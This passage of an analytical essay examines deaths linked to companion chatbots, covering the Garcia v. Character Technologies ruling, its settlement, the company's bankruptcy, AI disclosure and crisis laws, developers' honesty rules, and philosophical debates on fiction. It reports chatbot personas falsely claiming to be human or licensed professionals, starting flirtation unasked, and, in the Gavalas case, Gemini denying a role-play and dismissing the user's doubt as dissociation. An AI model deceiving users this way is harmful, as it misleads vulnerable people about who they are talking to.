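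### Defects in the app and ideas in the story

On product liability, Conway held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims concerned faults in the app itself, but not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" it contained. American courts generally don't treat ideas, words and images as products. In one case she cited, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that any harm came from the game's expressive ideas. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a man blamed it for distracting the driver who hit him, because his complaint was about the app and not about anything it expressed.

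She gave the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide as examples of content. Her examples of design were the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, ways to report problems, and ways for users to exclude indecent material. She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

This division works for an age check but not very well for the fictional frame. Typing dots are part of the app, but a character's "uhm" is a word in the dialogue, and a novelist who gives a nervous character a stammer is expressing something. A persona that never drops the role is even harder to classify. "Please do my sweet king" is surely expression within the app, but it is also the evidence for what is arguably a defect, that the program answered a boy's farewell as if it were the next line of a romance. Conway offered no test for such cases.

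An age check would not have kept Sewell out, because he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. It would have helped only if the company had used his age to change what the characters wrote.

Conway came closer to what may have gone wrong between Sewell and Daenerys when she considered whether Google could be liable for supplying a part of the product, because she had to say what the alleged defect was. She described a humanlike model that led Sewell to ascribe "too much meaning to the text", although the characters have no "accountability for what is said". The second phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of language models, which the complaint quotes. Being accountable for a statement means vouching for it, so the alleged defect is that the app led Sewell to take statements made within the story as sincere.

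Garcia also alleged that the characters' messages to her son broke a Florida law that makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity live online for someone under 16. It is debatable whether a character that narrates an act in writing simulates it. Conway found that both sides offered only "conclusory statements" on this question and let the claim proceed.

### Did the characters deceive him?

Garcia's claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act bore most directly on the fictional frame. She had to allege a deceptive act that caused actual damage and, if the claim amounted to fraud, describe the deception precisely. Conway accepted two kinds of deceptive conduct: characters that insist they are real people when users ask, and characters with labels such as "Psychologist" that claim expertise in named treatments.

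The company objected that Garcia had not alleged that any of this affected Sewell. Conway disagreed, quoting the complaint's statement that he lacked the maturity to understand that Daenerys "was not real". She noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences, but she let the claim proceed because of his alleged belief that Daenerys was real.

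That belief would have caused trouble at a trial. A character that claims to be a real person deceives users about who is typing, and Sewell very probably knew that nobody was. He apparently believed, mistakenly, that Daenerys loved him and was waiting for him in Westeros. The order uses "real" for both ideas. This is acceptable when a judge has to read a complaint generously, but a jury would have needed to find a deceptive act that led to the belief he held.

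The order never mentions the disclaimer, although every chat carried it. The company could later have used the disclaimer as evidence that it had deceived nobody, but this would have helped less against the claim that it failed to warn of danger. Under the Florida law that Conway cites, such a claim fails if the plaintiff didn't read the warning label or already knew the risks. But the disclaimer warned that the characters' messages were made up, not that the app was dangerous. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers.

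### FIRE's objection

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, criticized Conway for "only a cursory analysis" in its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. When the company asked for permission to appeal immediately, FIRE filed a brief in support. It argued that the First Amendment must protect AI output just as it protects expression made with any other tool, and that without an immediate appeal, a ruling with such wide implications might stand for years before a higher court could review it. No appeal court had ruled on the question when the parties settled.

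Comparing a model to a tool works well when someone uses it to write a pamphlet. On Character.AI, the comparison makes the user the author and the program his pen, which describes Sewell's editing quite well but not the replies he waited for and left unchanged.

FIRE's criticism of the analysis is stronger. Conway spent about five pages on whether the output was speech and never explained what would have persuaded her that it was. But the company's briefs had given her little to work with, and she had no evidence about how the replies were produced. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued before the ruling that the First Amendment question needed a factual record. That seems right, because without one nobody could say how far the persona's description, the company's training or Sewell's own messages had determined Daenerys's replies.

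Like Garcia's lawyers, the clinic also argued that the outputs lack human intent. It added that the First Amendment, like copyright law, should not protect works that no human made. The comparison with copyright is less convincing, because the right to read a text doesn't depend on anyone owning it. For example, the government may not ban *Anna Karenina*, even though nobody owns its copyright.

The lack of evidence hurt the defendants too. Conway relied on allegations that Google's employees had raised concerns about its chatbot technology before Shazeer left in 2021. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider what Google had done since then to correct the problems.

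A ruling that the output was speech might not have ended the case, because American law gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. Daenerys's "come home" can plausibly be called fiction, but "I am a real person", in reply to a customer who sincerely wants to know, looks much more like a false statement about the product. For the fiction defence to cover both statements, the company would have had to show that an answer to a question asked outside the story is still part of the story.

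### A settlement instead of an answer

Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and let the other claims proceed. Conway also dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case at Garcia's request. On the day the order became public, Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) called the order "truly historic". The parties then began to gather evidence, with a deadline of 4 May 2026.

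The parties settled before that date. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court dockets, reports that they all gave notice of a mediated settlement in principle on 7 January 2026. Several other families had sued the company, and most of their suits ended in one "global settlement", which a California probate court approved in July. On 15 October 2026 Sewell's parents dismissed their case with prejudice, so they cannot bring the same claims again. The terms are not on the docket.

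No court decided whether the output was speech, whether the app was defective, or whether a defect contributed to Sewell's death. No jury considered what he believed about Daenerys, or whether a line of small print could have corrected that belief. A trial would have been the best chance to learn what he meant by "home". The public still cannot read the redacted message he sent the chatbot minutes before he died.

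### The states and the sale

State officials have continued to accuse Character.AI of misleading people about who they were talking to. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy case. It alleges that chatbots "posed as adults and licensed professionals", and lists the kinds of character on offer, including celebrities, children's cartoon characters, and supposed psychologists and doctors. A child who learns from chatting with a cartoon character that the app's profiles are fictional may still believe that a doctor on the app is real.

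Kentucky's lawsuit adds little on this point. The state sued in January 2026 with many allegations blacked out, and filed an unredacted version on 7 October. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes several of the newly visible exchanges, and no character claims to be human in any of them. Horwitz cautions that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, so it is impossible to tell which ones users meant as role-play. At least one user, however, complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive.

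Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, three days before Sewell's parents dismissed their case. The Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed selling the company's assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. If the court agrees, people with such claims may find it hard to bring them against the app's next owner.

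The company announced the winners of the auction on 2 December, in the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash and that the deal included 21 million user accounts. Disney won a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and some of its own legal claims, for $20 million.

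As of 5 December 2026, no judge had approved either sale. The court had planned to hear objections on 3 and 4 December, but the hearing is now due on 7 and 8 December. If the sales go through, existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not pass to Smirks and Pangs. The company did not say in its announcement what will happen to the under-18s' chats, which are probably the largest record anywhere of how teenagers talk to a persona.

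## 2023 to 2026: labels, reminders and bans tested against the three deaths

Lawmakers and companies have introduced safeguards since 2023. Nearly all came too late for any of the three users, but this section considers what each would have done at the most important point in each user's conversation. For Pierre, that was probably his offer to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save the planet. For Sewell, it was the message "What if I told you I could come home right now?", and for Bue, it was when he asked Billie several times to assure him that she was real.

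The table lists estimates of how each safeguard would have affected the conversation if it had worked as its designers intended, which is a generous assumption. A better reply would not necessarily have prevented a death.

| Safeguard | Pierre's offer | Sewell's "come home" | Bue's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | Almost none, since he knew | Little, since he very probably knew | Some, if he saw it and trusted it over Billie |
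| Reminder every three hours | Little beyond a pause | Little, and it might have upset him | Probably none, since the chat was short |
| Hotline notice after a suicidal message | Likely to appear, but it would not have contradicted Eliza | Likely in earlier chats, unlikely here | None |
| Program that drops the persona in a crisis | The best chance of any safeguard here | Good in earlier chats, uncertain here | None |
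| No open-ended chat for minors | None | Large, if it had applied from the start | None |
| No denying being an AI to a sincere asker | Little | Little, since he is not known to have asked | The best chance at this moment |
| No flirting that the user did not start | Some | Unclear, since he may have wanted the romance | Large, because it would have acted before he had to ask |

### What the disclosure laws require

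New York's rule is the simplest. It requires the operator of an AI companion to tell every user, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to LexBlog. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day, with the money going to a suicide prevention fund.

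California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to give adults a notice only if "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Operators must give the notice to users they know to be minors in every case, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the text of the law.

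The law also exempts chatbot characters in video games if they can discuss only the game, according to the Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots*. This exemption is sensible because such a character can't talk with players about their lives outside the game. The Daenerys chatbot would not have qualified, since Sewell also told it about his day.

Maine's law, which took effect in September 2025, covers far more businesses. It forbids anyone to use a chatbot in "trade and commerce" in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. *Maine Revised Statutes* (Maine Legislature, 2025) treats a breach as an unfair trade practice. Verrill (2025), a law firm, points out that businesses don't have to disclose in every case and can judge for themselves whether a reasonable consumer would be deceived. A company might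 argue that a free, flirtatious chat isn't commerce.

ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that California's duty resembles one in the European Union. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. Under the Act's timetable, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

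Pierre is the only one of the three whom any of these laws would cover today, because Sewell lived in Florida and Bue in New Jersey. But he would also have gained the least from a disclosure, since he already knew that Eliza was a chatbot.

Bue did make the mistake that these laws address. Even for him, much depends on the details. Meta showed a notice at the start of the chat, which might well have satisfied the European rule, and Billie's first few messages then pushed it off the screen. The American "reasonable" tests ask about an imagined person with ordinary judgment, and Bue had told the program that he was confused. Meta could have pointed to the letters "AI" under Billie's name and argued that nobody reasonable would be misled. (A lawyer for the other side could point to "I'm REAL".)

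New York's rule would have protected him better, since it covers all users and requires a plain statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice would also have reappeared each new day he wrote to Billie. The three-hour reminder probably wouldn't have appeared, because their whole correspondence was about a thousand words long.

None of these notice rules deals directly with a persona that contradicts the notice. An operator could display the notice New York requires, and the persona could then write "I'm REAL." Ordinary consumer law might treat that as deception, but Bue would still have had to decide which of two statements from the same company to believe, one of them addressed to him by a persona he liked.

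### Reminders for people who already know

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, defended the reminders on other grounds. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he accepted that users know they are talking to an AI, but said "you start to treat it like it is a human". He expected an interruption to slow the growth of feelings and attachment.

This is a better argument than the one from mistaken identity, because it fits Pierre and Sewell. But it assumes that repeating a fact will change a reaction that knowing the fact didn't prevent. Gendler's visitors to the glass walkway already believe that it will hold, and reading this on another sign probably wouldn't make them less afraid. A pause might help whatever words appear in it, because it gives the user a chance to put the phone down or a parent a chance to walk in.

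Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued that the reminders could do harm in an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026. The Independent gives the paper's title as "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky".

In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it a mistake to expect reminders to reduce risk much for "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". These users already know they are talking to a chatbot.

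The other part concerns isolated people, for whom the reminder may be painful. Someone who confides in a chatbot because of a distressing problem now has a second problem, that their confidant is fundamentally separate from them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want to keep reminders, but they want researchers to find out when to send them and when to hold them back. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want studies of the best wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence.

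The reminder "this is not a human" would have meant to Sewell, who missed Daenerys, that she could never come to him in Florida. He had already concluded that, and it was why he wanted to go to her. The published messages don't show whether a reminder on his last evening might have made him hesitate or strengthened his belief that he could be with her only by dying.

The argument is much weaker in Bue's case. Learning that Billie was a program would have hurt and perhaps embarrassed him, but he would have stayed home.

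These conclusions rest on individual cases because experimental evidence is missing. The opinion paper reports no trial, and there seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave reminders to some companion users but not others and compared their beliefs, attachment and behaviour. Such a trial would have to measure the three separately, because a reminder could leave already correct beliefs unchanged and still shorten conversations or make users lonelier. It would also need people who had used a companion for months, since volunteers who first meet a persona in a laboratory have no attachment for the reminder to affect.

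Until someone runs that trial, both Bores's expectation and the warning from Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are plausible guesses, since New York has in effect started a very large experiment without a control group.

### Interrupting the story in a crisis

New York and California also require more than a label. Under New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, an AI companion must have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm in a user's messages. When it detects either, it must give the user a notice referring them to a crisis service.

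California's crisis clause also covers what the chatbot says. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to crisis services if the user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the operator must publish its details.

Pierre wrote openly about suicide, so a working detector would have found his messages. Deciding how the chatbot should respond is harder. A hotline notice can appear above a persona that carries on in character, as happened on Chai after his death, and both laws seem to allow this as long as the persona's own messages stay within the rules. Eliza's promise that they would live together in paradise doesn't mention suicide, so a filter might have let it through.

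Leaving the model to find a good reply has not worked well either. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages, some explicit and others less so, to five companion apps and rated more than half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, also from 2025, gave chatbots a scenario with a person at risk of suicide and found "significant gaps" in their handling of it, including a failure to assess the risk. Newer models may do better on plain statements, but test messages of this kind don't follow months of romance, which made it so hard for Daenerys to reply well.

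A more drastic design would drop the persona altogether. De Ketelaere wanted Pierre's exchange with Eliza to stop as soon as the word suicide came up. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, instead advised the model to acknowledge the person's feelings, suggest talking to someone they trust, give crisis numbers, and "never change or quit the conversation". That guidance was written for ChatGPT, whose users are not usually acting out a love story, but it also makes sense for those who are, because a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts shouldn't lose their only listener.

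The two views are compatible if the program drops the fiction but keeps talking to the user. With Pierre, it would have had to say that it was a program, could not save the planet in return for his death, and would not be with him afterwards. No other safeguard in the table addresses what he seems to have believed. It might still have failed, because he had taken a Bible verse for a sign from Eliza and could have decided that the company had silenced her.

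Sewell gave the program several such chances in earlier months, when he wrote explicitly about killing himself. On the last evening he wrote about coming home, and only a system that took his earlier messages into account could have treated that as a warning.

Such a system would raise many false alarms, since characters in role-play often threaten to die and long for reunions. Interrupting a scene does the player little harm. The more serious problem is that users learn which words end the story. By Barron's account, Daenerys already resisted the word "suicide" but not Sewell's talk of reaching her. A stricter filter on explicit words alone would have given him another reason to use coded language.

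None of this would have helped Bue, who had no wish to die. His message "I am not going to die before I meet you" might have triggered a hotline notice by mistake. The warning signs in his chat were a stroke, confusion, and a request for an address, and the crisis clauses of the two laws don't cover anything like these.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that operators must report their number of crisis referrals each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. These figures will show how often a notice appeared, but not what the persona wrote underneath it. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, a 2026 editorial about SB 243, argues that the safety of a distressed adolescent awake late at night depends on how the system behaves, whatever disclosures and policy documents the company has on file.

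### Closing the chat to minors

After Sewell's death, Character.AI rewrote its disclaimer to tell users that the character was an AI chatbot and not a real person, and that they should treat everything it said as fiction. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers and a notice after an hour of use. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It would limit them to two hours of such chat a day until then, and would also introduce new age checks.

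The new disclaimer at least mentions AI, but it is as broad as the old one and still applies to a persona's good advice as well as its story.

Ending open-ended chat, unlike a label or reminder, doesn't depend on what the user believes. If Character.AI had done this before April 2023, and had known Sewell's age, he would not have had those ten months with Daenerys. This is the strongest entry in his column of the table. No one can know whether he would have gone to another app or been any happier.

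But if the company had closed his account in February 2024, it would have done roughly what his parents did when they took his phone. A ban can prevent an attachment, but it may be dangerous to someone who has already formed one, and the two-hour limit in the autumn of 2025 would have softened the change only a little. The same concern applies to any teenager who lost a persona that November.

Meta also focused on teenagers. Soon after the Reuters articles of August 2025, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or talk romantically with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with the characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters while it worked on a new version.

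These changes are substantial, but they would have helped Bue no more than the first ones. Age is a convenient way to sort users because companies can ask for it or estimate it. Bue's age would have put him in the group treated as less vulnerable, but the facts that made him vulnerable were in his messages to Billie.

### What a persona must answer when the user means it

Some developers have rules about the question that Bue asked. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January, sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and Anthropic also uses it in training. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the rule in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*: "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". It applies even while Claude is playing another AI persona, so a company that builds a persona like Billie on Claude can give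 her a name and a manner but can't have her tell such a user that she is a woman.

The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. If a user asks Claude to play a ship's doctor and then, as the wounded captain, asks "Are you really a doctor?", Claude can say yes. This is close to Searle's account of fiction.

The word "sincerely" is hard to apply because a question's wording doesn't settle whether the user means it. The model has to infer that from the rest of the conversation. Bue's case was easy by that standard, given how often he asked and what he had written about his stroke. He also hadn't set up the role-play.

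Sewell had chosen to talk to Daenerys and played Daenero opposite her, so the exception for role-play would have covered much of what she wrote until he asked something sincere. No such question is known. Pierre's case is borderline. He apparently wanted to know what Eliza could do, and Eliza could have said it was an AI while still claiming it could save the planet. He needed the broader duty of honesty to cover claims about the program's abilities.

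OpenAI's October 2025 edition covered this with a general rule, "Do not lie". In one example, a company tells a bot named Fred to hide the fact that it runs on GPT-4. Fred may deflect questions about this, but the approved answer still calls him "just a bot". In another, a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, and the model may supply them because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". That phrase is a good test for role-play because it distinguishes the satire request from the case of Bue, who did have that expectation.

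However, a company or a user could override the rule with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI relied on its separate usage policies to deal with companies that used its models to mislead people. An instruction to play a human is harmless enough when it comes from the user, but it is worrying when it comes from the company that writes the persona, because the user can't see it.

A less obvious rule in the same edition would have done more for Bue. Under the heading "Respect real-world ties", the model may not "proactively escalate emotional closeness", which includes flirting that the user didn't invite. OpenAI gave this rule its highest level of authority, so neither companies nor users can switch it off. Billie's remark about a sisterly sleepover would have broken it near the start, well before the apartment that Bue asked about came up. In one of OpenAI's examples of a bad reply, the model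 tells a user not to worry about other people, "as I see you like they never could". Eliza's message that Pierre loved her more than he loved his wife is similar.

OpenAI has since revised the document several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers and how models should treat false premises. The update also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", a subject that mattered more to Pierre than any label. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the edition of 29 October 2026, which arranges the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override rules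 at the level "Do not lie" had in 2025, so the treatment of role-play has probably not changed much.

Rules like these are statements of intent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the October edition, quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The rules also bind only the company that writes them. Chai had adapted an open-source model, and Character.AI and Meta used their own models, so neither document would have governed Eliza, Daenerys or Billie.

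Companion companies could borrow one idea from the October 2026 edition, although OpenAI wrote it for programs that carry out tasks. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when there are signs that the task is a simulation. A persona could likewise treat the situation as real by default when a user asks for an address. If the user turns out to be playing, the scene can resume a moment later.

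## 2025 and 2026: does a lost fiction explain the deaths?

A company deciding how a persona should answer "are you real?" has to assume something about what goes wrong when the answer is bad. People who have written about the three deaths offer four kinds of explanation, and each, if true, should have left different evidence in the record.

| Explanation | What went wrong | What the record should contain if it is right |
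|---|---|---|
| Lost fiction | The user started with a story and came to take it for fact | Play early on, belief later |
| False claims | The user never agreed to a story, and the product stated falsehoods | Serious questions, false answers, and a user who relied on them |
| Harm through fiction | The user knew it was a story, and attachment, dependence or the content did the damage | Awareness all along, with growing need |
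| Circumstances | Illness, isolation and other troubles did most of the work | Serious trouble that the chats don't account for |

Sewell's mother comes closest to the lost-fiction explanation when she alleges that Character.AI blurred fiction and reality. Bue's daughter Julie asked why the chatbot had to lie, which is a complaint about false claims. Philosophers have done the most to work out how a fiction can hurt someone who never mistakes it for fact. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), by Voinea, Register and colleagues, starts from cases that include Pierre's and Sewell's, and compares chatbots with novels and video games. It also quotes Roose, who writes that some sceptics see the lawsuits as "a moral panic based on shaky evidence". That is a rude way to put the serious position that troubled people were in danger before they opened an app.

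Several of these explanations may be true of one death, since a person can be both ill and misled. They still differ on what did most of the harm.

### Users who know and still feel

Fictionalism about chatbots is the view that people who talk with a program are playing make-believe, and that its messages count as somebody's words only within the game. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends it against the "global delusion thesis", which holds that people are deluded because they find meaning in a chatbot's meaningless output. Mallory accepts that the output is meaningless but argues that people need not be deluded, because they can treat the text as meaningful in the way that the children in Walton's example treat a stump as a bear.

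The test case is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. She had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with the DOCTOR script she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum put this sort of reaction down to "powerful delusional thinking". If she had really taken DOCTOR for a thinking being, Mallory replies, she would also have believed that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might have worried about switching it off at night. It is likelier that she was typing something personal and wanted some privacy. (Mallory grants that Weizenbaum was there to see it.)

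Fictionalists have an explanation for users whose feelings go further than their beliefs. Walton called what Charles feels at the horror film a "quasi-emotion", which is slightly misleading because Charles does feel it. A chatbot can sustain such feelings more than a novel can. A novel has the same text for everyone and comes to an end, while a chatbot's replies fit the user's own life and are available at any hour. The user also helps to write the story. Voinea and colleagues describe a 28-year-old woman, Ayrin, who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend named Leo and told it about her fantasies. ChatGPT then added its own detail, that Leo had two other lovers.

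Most of their evidence about users' beliefs is what users have said. Ayrin said she didn't believe Leo was real, though his effects on her life were. Another woman compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people read knowing the stories aren't true. Rosanna Ramos, who turned to a chatbot while she was in an abusive relationship, knew it was an AI and sometimes pretended otherwise. A user of a chatbot that imitated a dead man "just wanted to pretend it was really him", and thought this sounded silly.

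These quotations show that such users exist but not how common they are, and they probably make the theory look stronger than it is. People who agree to talk to a journalist or a researcher about a chatbot have had time to find a sensible way of putting it, and the remark about sounding silly suggests that admitting to more would be embarrassing. A survey would help only if it asked about the different meanings of "real" separately, because someone who ticks "I know it is an AI" may still think that it misses them. Chat logs record what people wrote when nobody was interviewing them, but they don't show whether someone who wrote "I love you" was playing along with a fiction or believed it.

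Behaviour might be better evidence than either. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* summarises a study that starts from the apparent paradox that people are deeply attached to AI characters yet have no qualms about wiping their memory or turning them off. Make-believe would explain this, since people don't feel guilty about closing a novel, but some users do have qualms. When the company behind the companion app Replika cut back its erotic role-play, many users grieved as if they had lost a partner.

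Mallory's argument from numbers has a similar limit. Mallory writes that if people didn't merely make believe, humanity would be facing mass delusion on a possibly unprecedented scale, which is hard to accept. That is a fair point about users in general, but we can infer very little from it about Pierre, Sewell and Bue, whom we know about only because something went badly wrong.

### Harm without a mistake

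A story can harm people who know it is fiction. Voinea and colleagues take their title from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. After it was published, there were reports of more suicides among young men, and researchers later named this kind of contagion the Werther effect. It did not require readers to believe that Werther existed. On this explanation, even a perfect disclaimer might not have reduced the harm, because there was no false belief to correct.

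Critics of companion chatbots also point to a slower process. Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* sets out the worry that people who respond to a chatbot as they would to a person become vulnerable to emotional dependence and exploitation. Much of Sewell's last year looks like this, from his withdrawal to what his mother came to see as grief, and it could have happened even if he understood that Daenerys was a chatbot.

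Sewell's journal is harder for a fictionalist to explain, although a fictionalist can explain part of the entry in which he and Daenerys both get depressed when they are apart. Readers imagine what characters do between chapters, and some fictionalists think chatbot users do the same for the hours between chats. Sewell may have been imagining Daenerys's loneliness in this way.

But a reader doesn't usually plan to join the characters. Sewell may have known that he could never reach Daenerys, found that unbearable, and used "coming home" as a private word for dying. In that case, longing would have harmed him rather than a lost fiction. The page of "I will shift" counts against this, because people repeat such phrases to get to another place. His attachment explains the ten months very well, but it explains the last evening only if he had given up hope of reaching Westeros, and the journal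 suggests that he hadn't.

Dependence also explains much of what happened in Pierre's six weeks with the chatbot. But he seems to have expected his death to help save the planet, and he couldn't have expected that if he had known the story was fiction.

Bue's case barely fits, because he left the house in the mistaken belief that Billie was real. If he had known she was invented, he might have gone on flirting with her for years at little risk.

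### Pretence needs someone who is pretending

An obvious objection to calling Bue's chat a game of make-believe is that he may not have been playing. Fictionalists can't dismiss this objection, because it follows from their own theory. Voinea and colleagues take from Walton a minimal condition for taking part in make-believe, that players must consider themselves subject to the rules of the game, and a man who doesn't know there is a game can't meet that condition.

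Mallory admits this. Someone who believes a Ouija board passes on messages from the dead may be deluded, but friends who play with one are not. A person who argues with a bot on Twitter would rightly deny that any game is going on. So fictionalism describes users who are pretending, but it doesn't establish which users those are and can't show that Bue was one of them.

Some fictionalists have tried to loosen the condition by pointing out that pretence doesn't have to be deliberate. People who reply "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout act as if it were a person, without deciding to imagine anything. That seems right about checkouts, but applying it to every case would make the theory impossible to test, since any sincere-looking message could count as unreflective play.

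Most people stop pretending when continuing would take real effort or risk. A child who serves mud pies doesn't swallow one. Thanking a machine takes neither effort nor risk, so a user can easily do it as part of a pretence. But Bue defied his family for a whole day and jogged to the station in the dark, which can't usefully be called pretence.

Voinea and colleagues' idea of "leaky" fiction fits the cases in the middle better. Chapter headings in novels and loading screens in video games remind people that they are entering or leaving a made-up world. Companion apps look like messaging services instead. They also imitate the way friends talk. A line like "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" relies on the ordinary expectation that you answer people who miss you. Voinea and colleagues believe that companies weaken the boundary on purpose because attachment is profitable,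 but they say only that this is "presumably not accidental" and cite no internal document from any of the three companies.

Leaking describes Sewell's year rather well. He started in plain fiction, as one Targaryen writing to another, and nothing then marked when he was writing about himself. Lost fiction is the best single description of what happened to him, provided that "lost" can mean partly lost. He seems to have remembered that Daenerys was a chatbot but forgotten that she was not in any actual place.

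The leak metaphor fits Pierre and Bue less well, because neither of them clearly started with a story that could leak. Voinea and colleagues treat Character.AI's notice that everything was made up as the company's acknowledgement that it was offering fiction. Meta acknowledged in its notice only that an AI wrote the messages, and Chai's founders talked about friends rather than fiction.

Mallory's explanation of how people learn from chatbots raises a further difficulty. Mallory holds that everything Siri produces is make-believe, but that people can still learn from Siri when a film starts because they carry claims out of the game and into the world. They treat the program as a character who answers questions, and they rely on the answers because the system behind it is reliable, as they do with a pocket calculator. This is surely how most people use chatbots. It also means that a user who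 is happily playing can still take an address seriously, since addresses, like film times, are the sort of thing people carry out of the game. The make-believe contains no rule about which answers are safe to rely on outside it, and Billie's messages gave Bue no hint that 123 Main Street was unsafe to rely on.

### A man who asked whether it was a game

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, asked Google's chatbot Gemini outright whether they were in a story, according to a lawsuit over his death. None of the three earlier users is known to have asked a chatbot this. Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. Gizmodo reports that he asked whether a plan costing $250 a month would give him "true AI companionship", and that he upgraded on 15 August. He died by suicide on 2 October. His father sued Google in March 2026, and the account that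 follows relies largely on his complaint.

Within days of the upgrade, Gemini was telling Gavalas that it was deflecting asteroids from Earth. He asked whether this was a role-playing experience so realistic that it made the player question whether it was a game. The Miami Herald quotes the alleged answer: "Is this a 'role playing experience'? No." *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) adds that Gemini called his question a "classic dissociation response".

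That answer is arguably worse than "I'm REAL". Billie's reply was false, but Bue could still ask again, and he did. The reply to Gavalas treated the question itself as a symptom, which gave a user who accepted it a reason to stop asking.

Gavalas called the chatbot Xia and often spoke to it aloud. According to Fortune, the suit claims he came to believe that his "AI wife" was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. On 29 September, the complaint alleges, he drove to the area with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck that Gemini had described. No truck came, and he went home. He evidently believed the truck was real, since he went to intercept it, and he kept his other beliefs after it failed to appear. The messages later presented his death as a way for the two of them to be together.

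A Google spokesperson told Chow that Gavalas's conversations with Gemini were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google maintains that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Engadget's *Gemini encouraged a man to commit suicide* partly supports the company. Transcripts that the *Wall Street Journal* reviewed show Gemini reminding Gavalas several times that it was an AI engaged in role-play, and then resuming the scenario.

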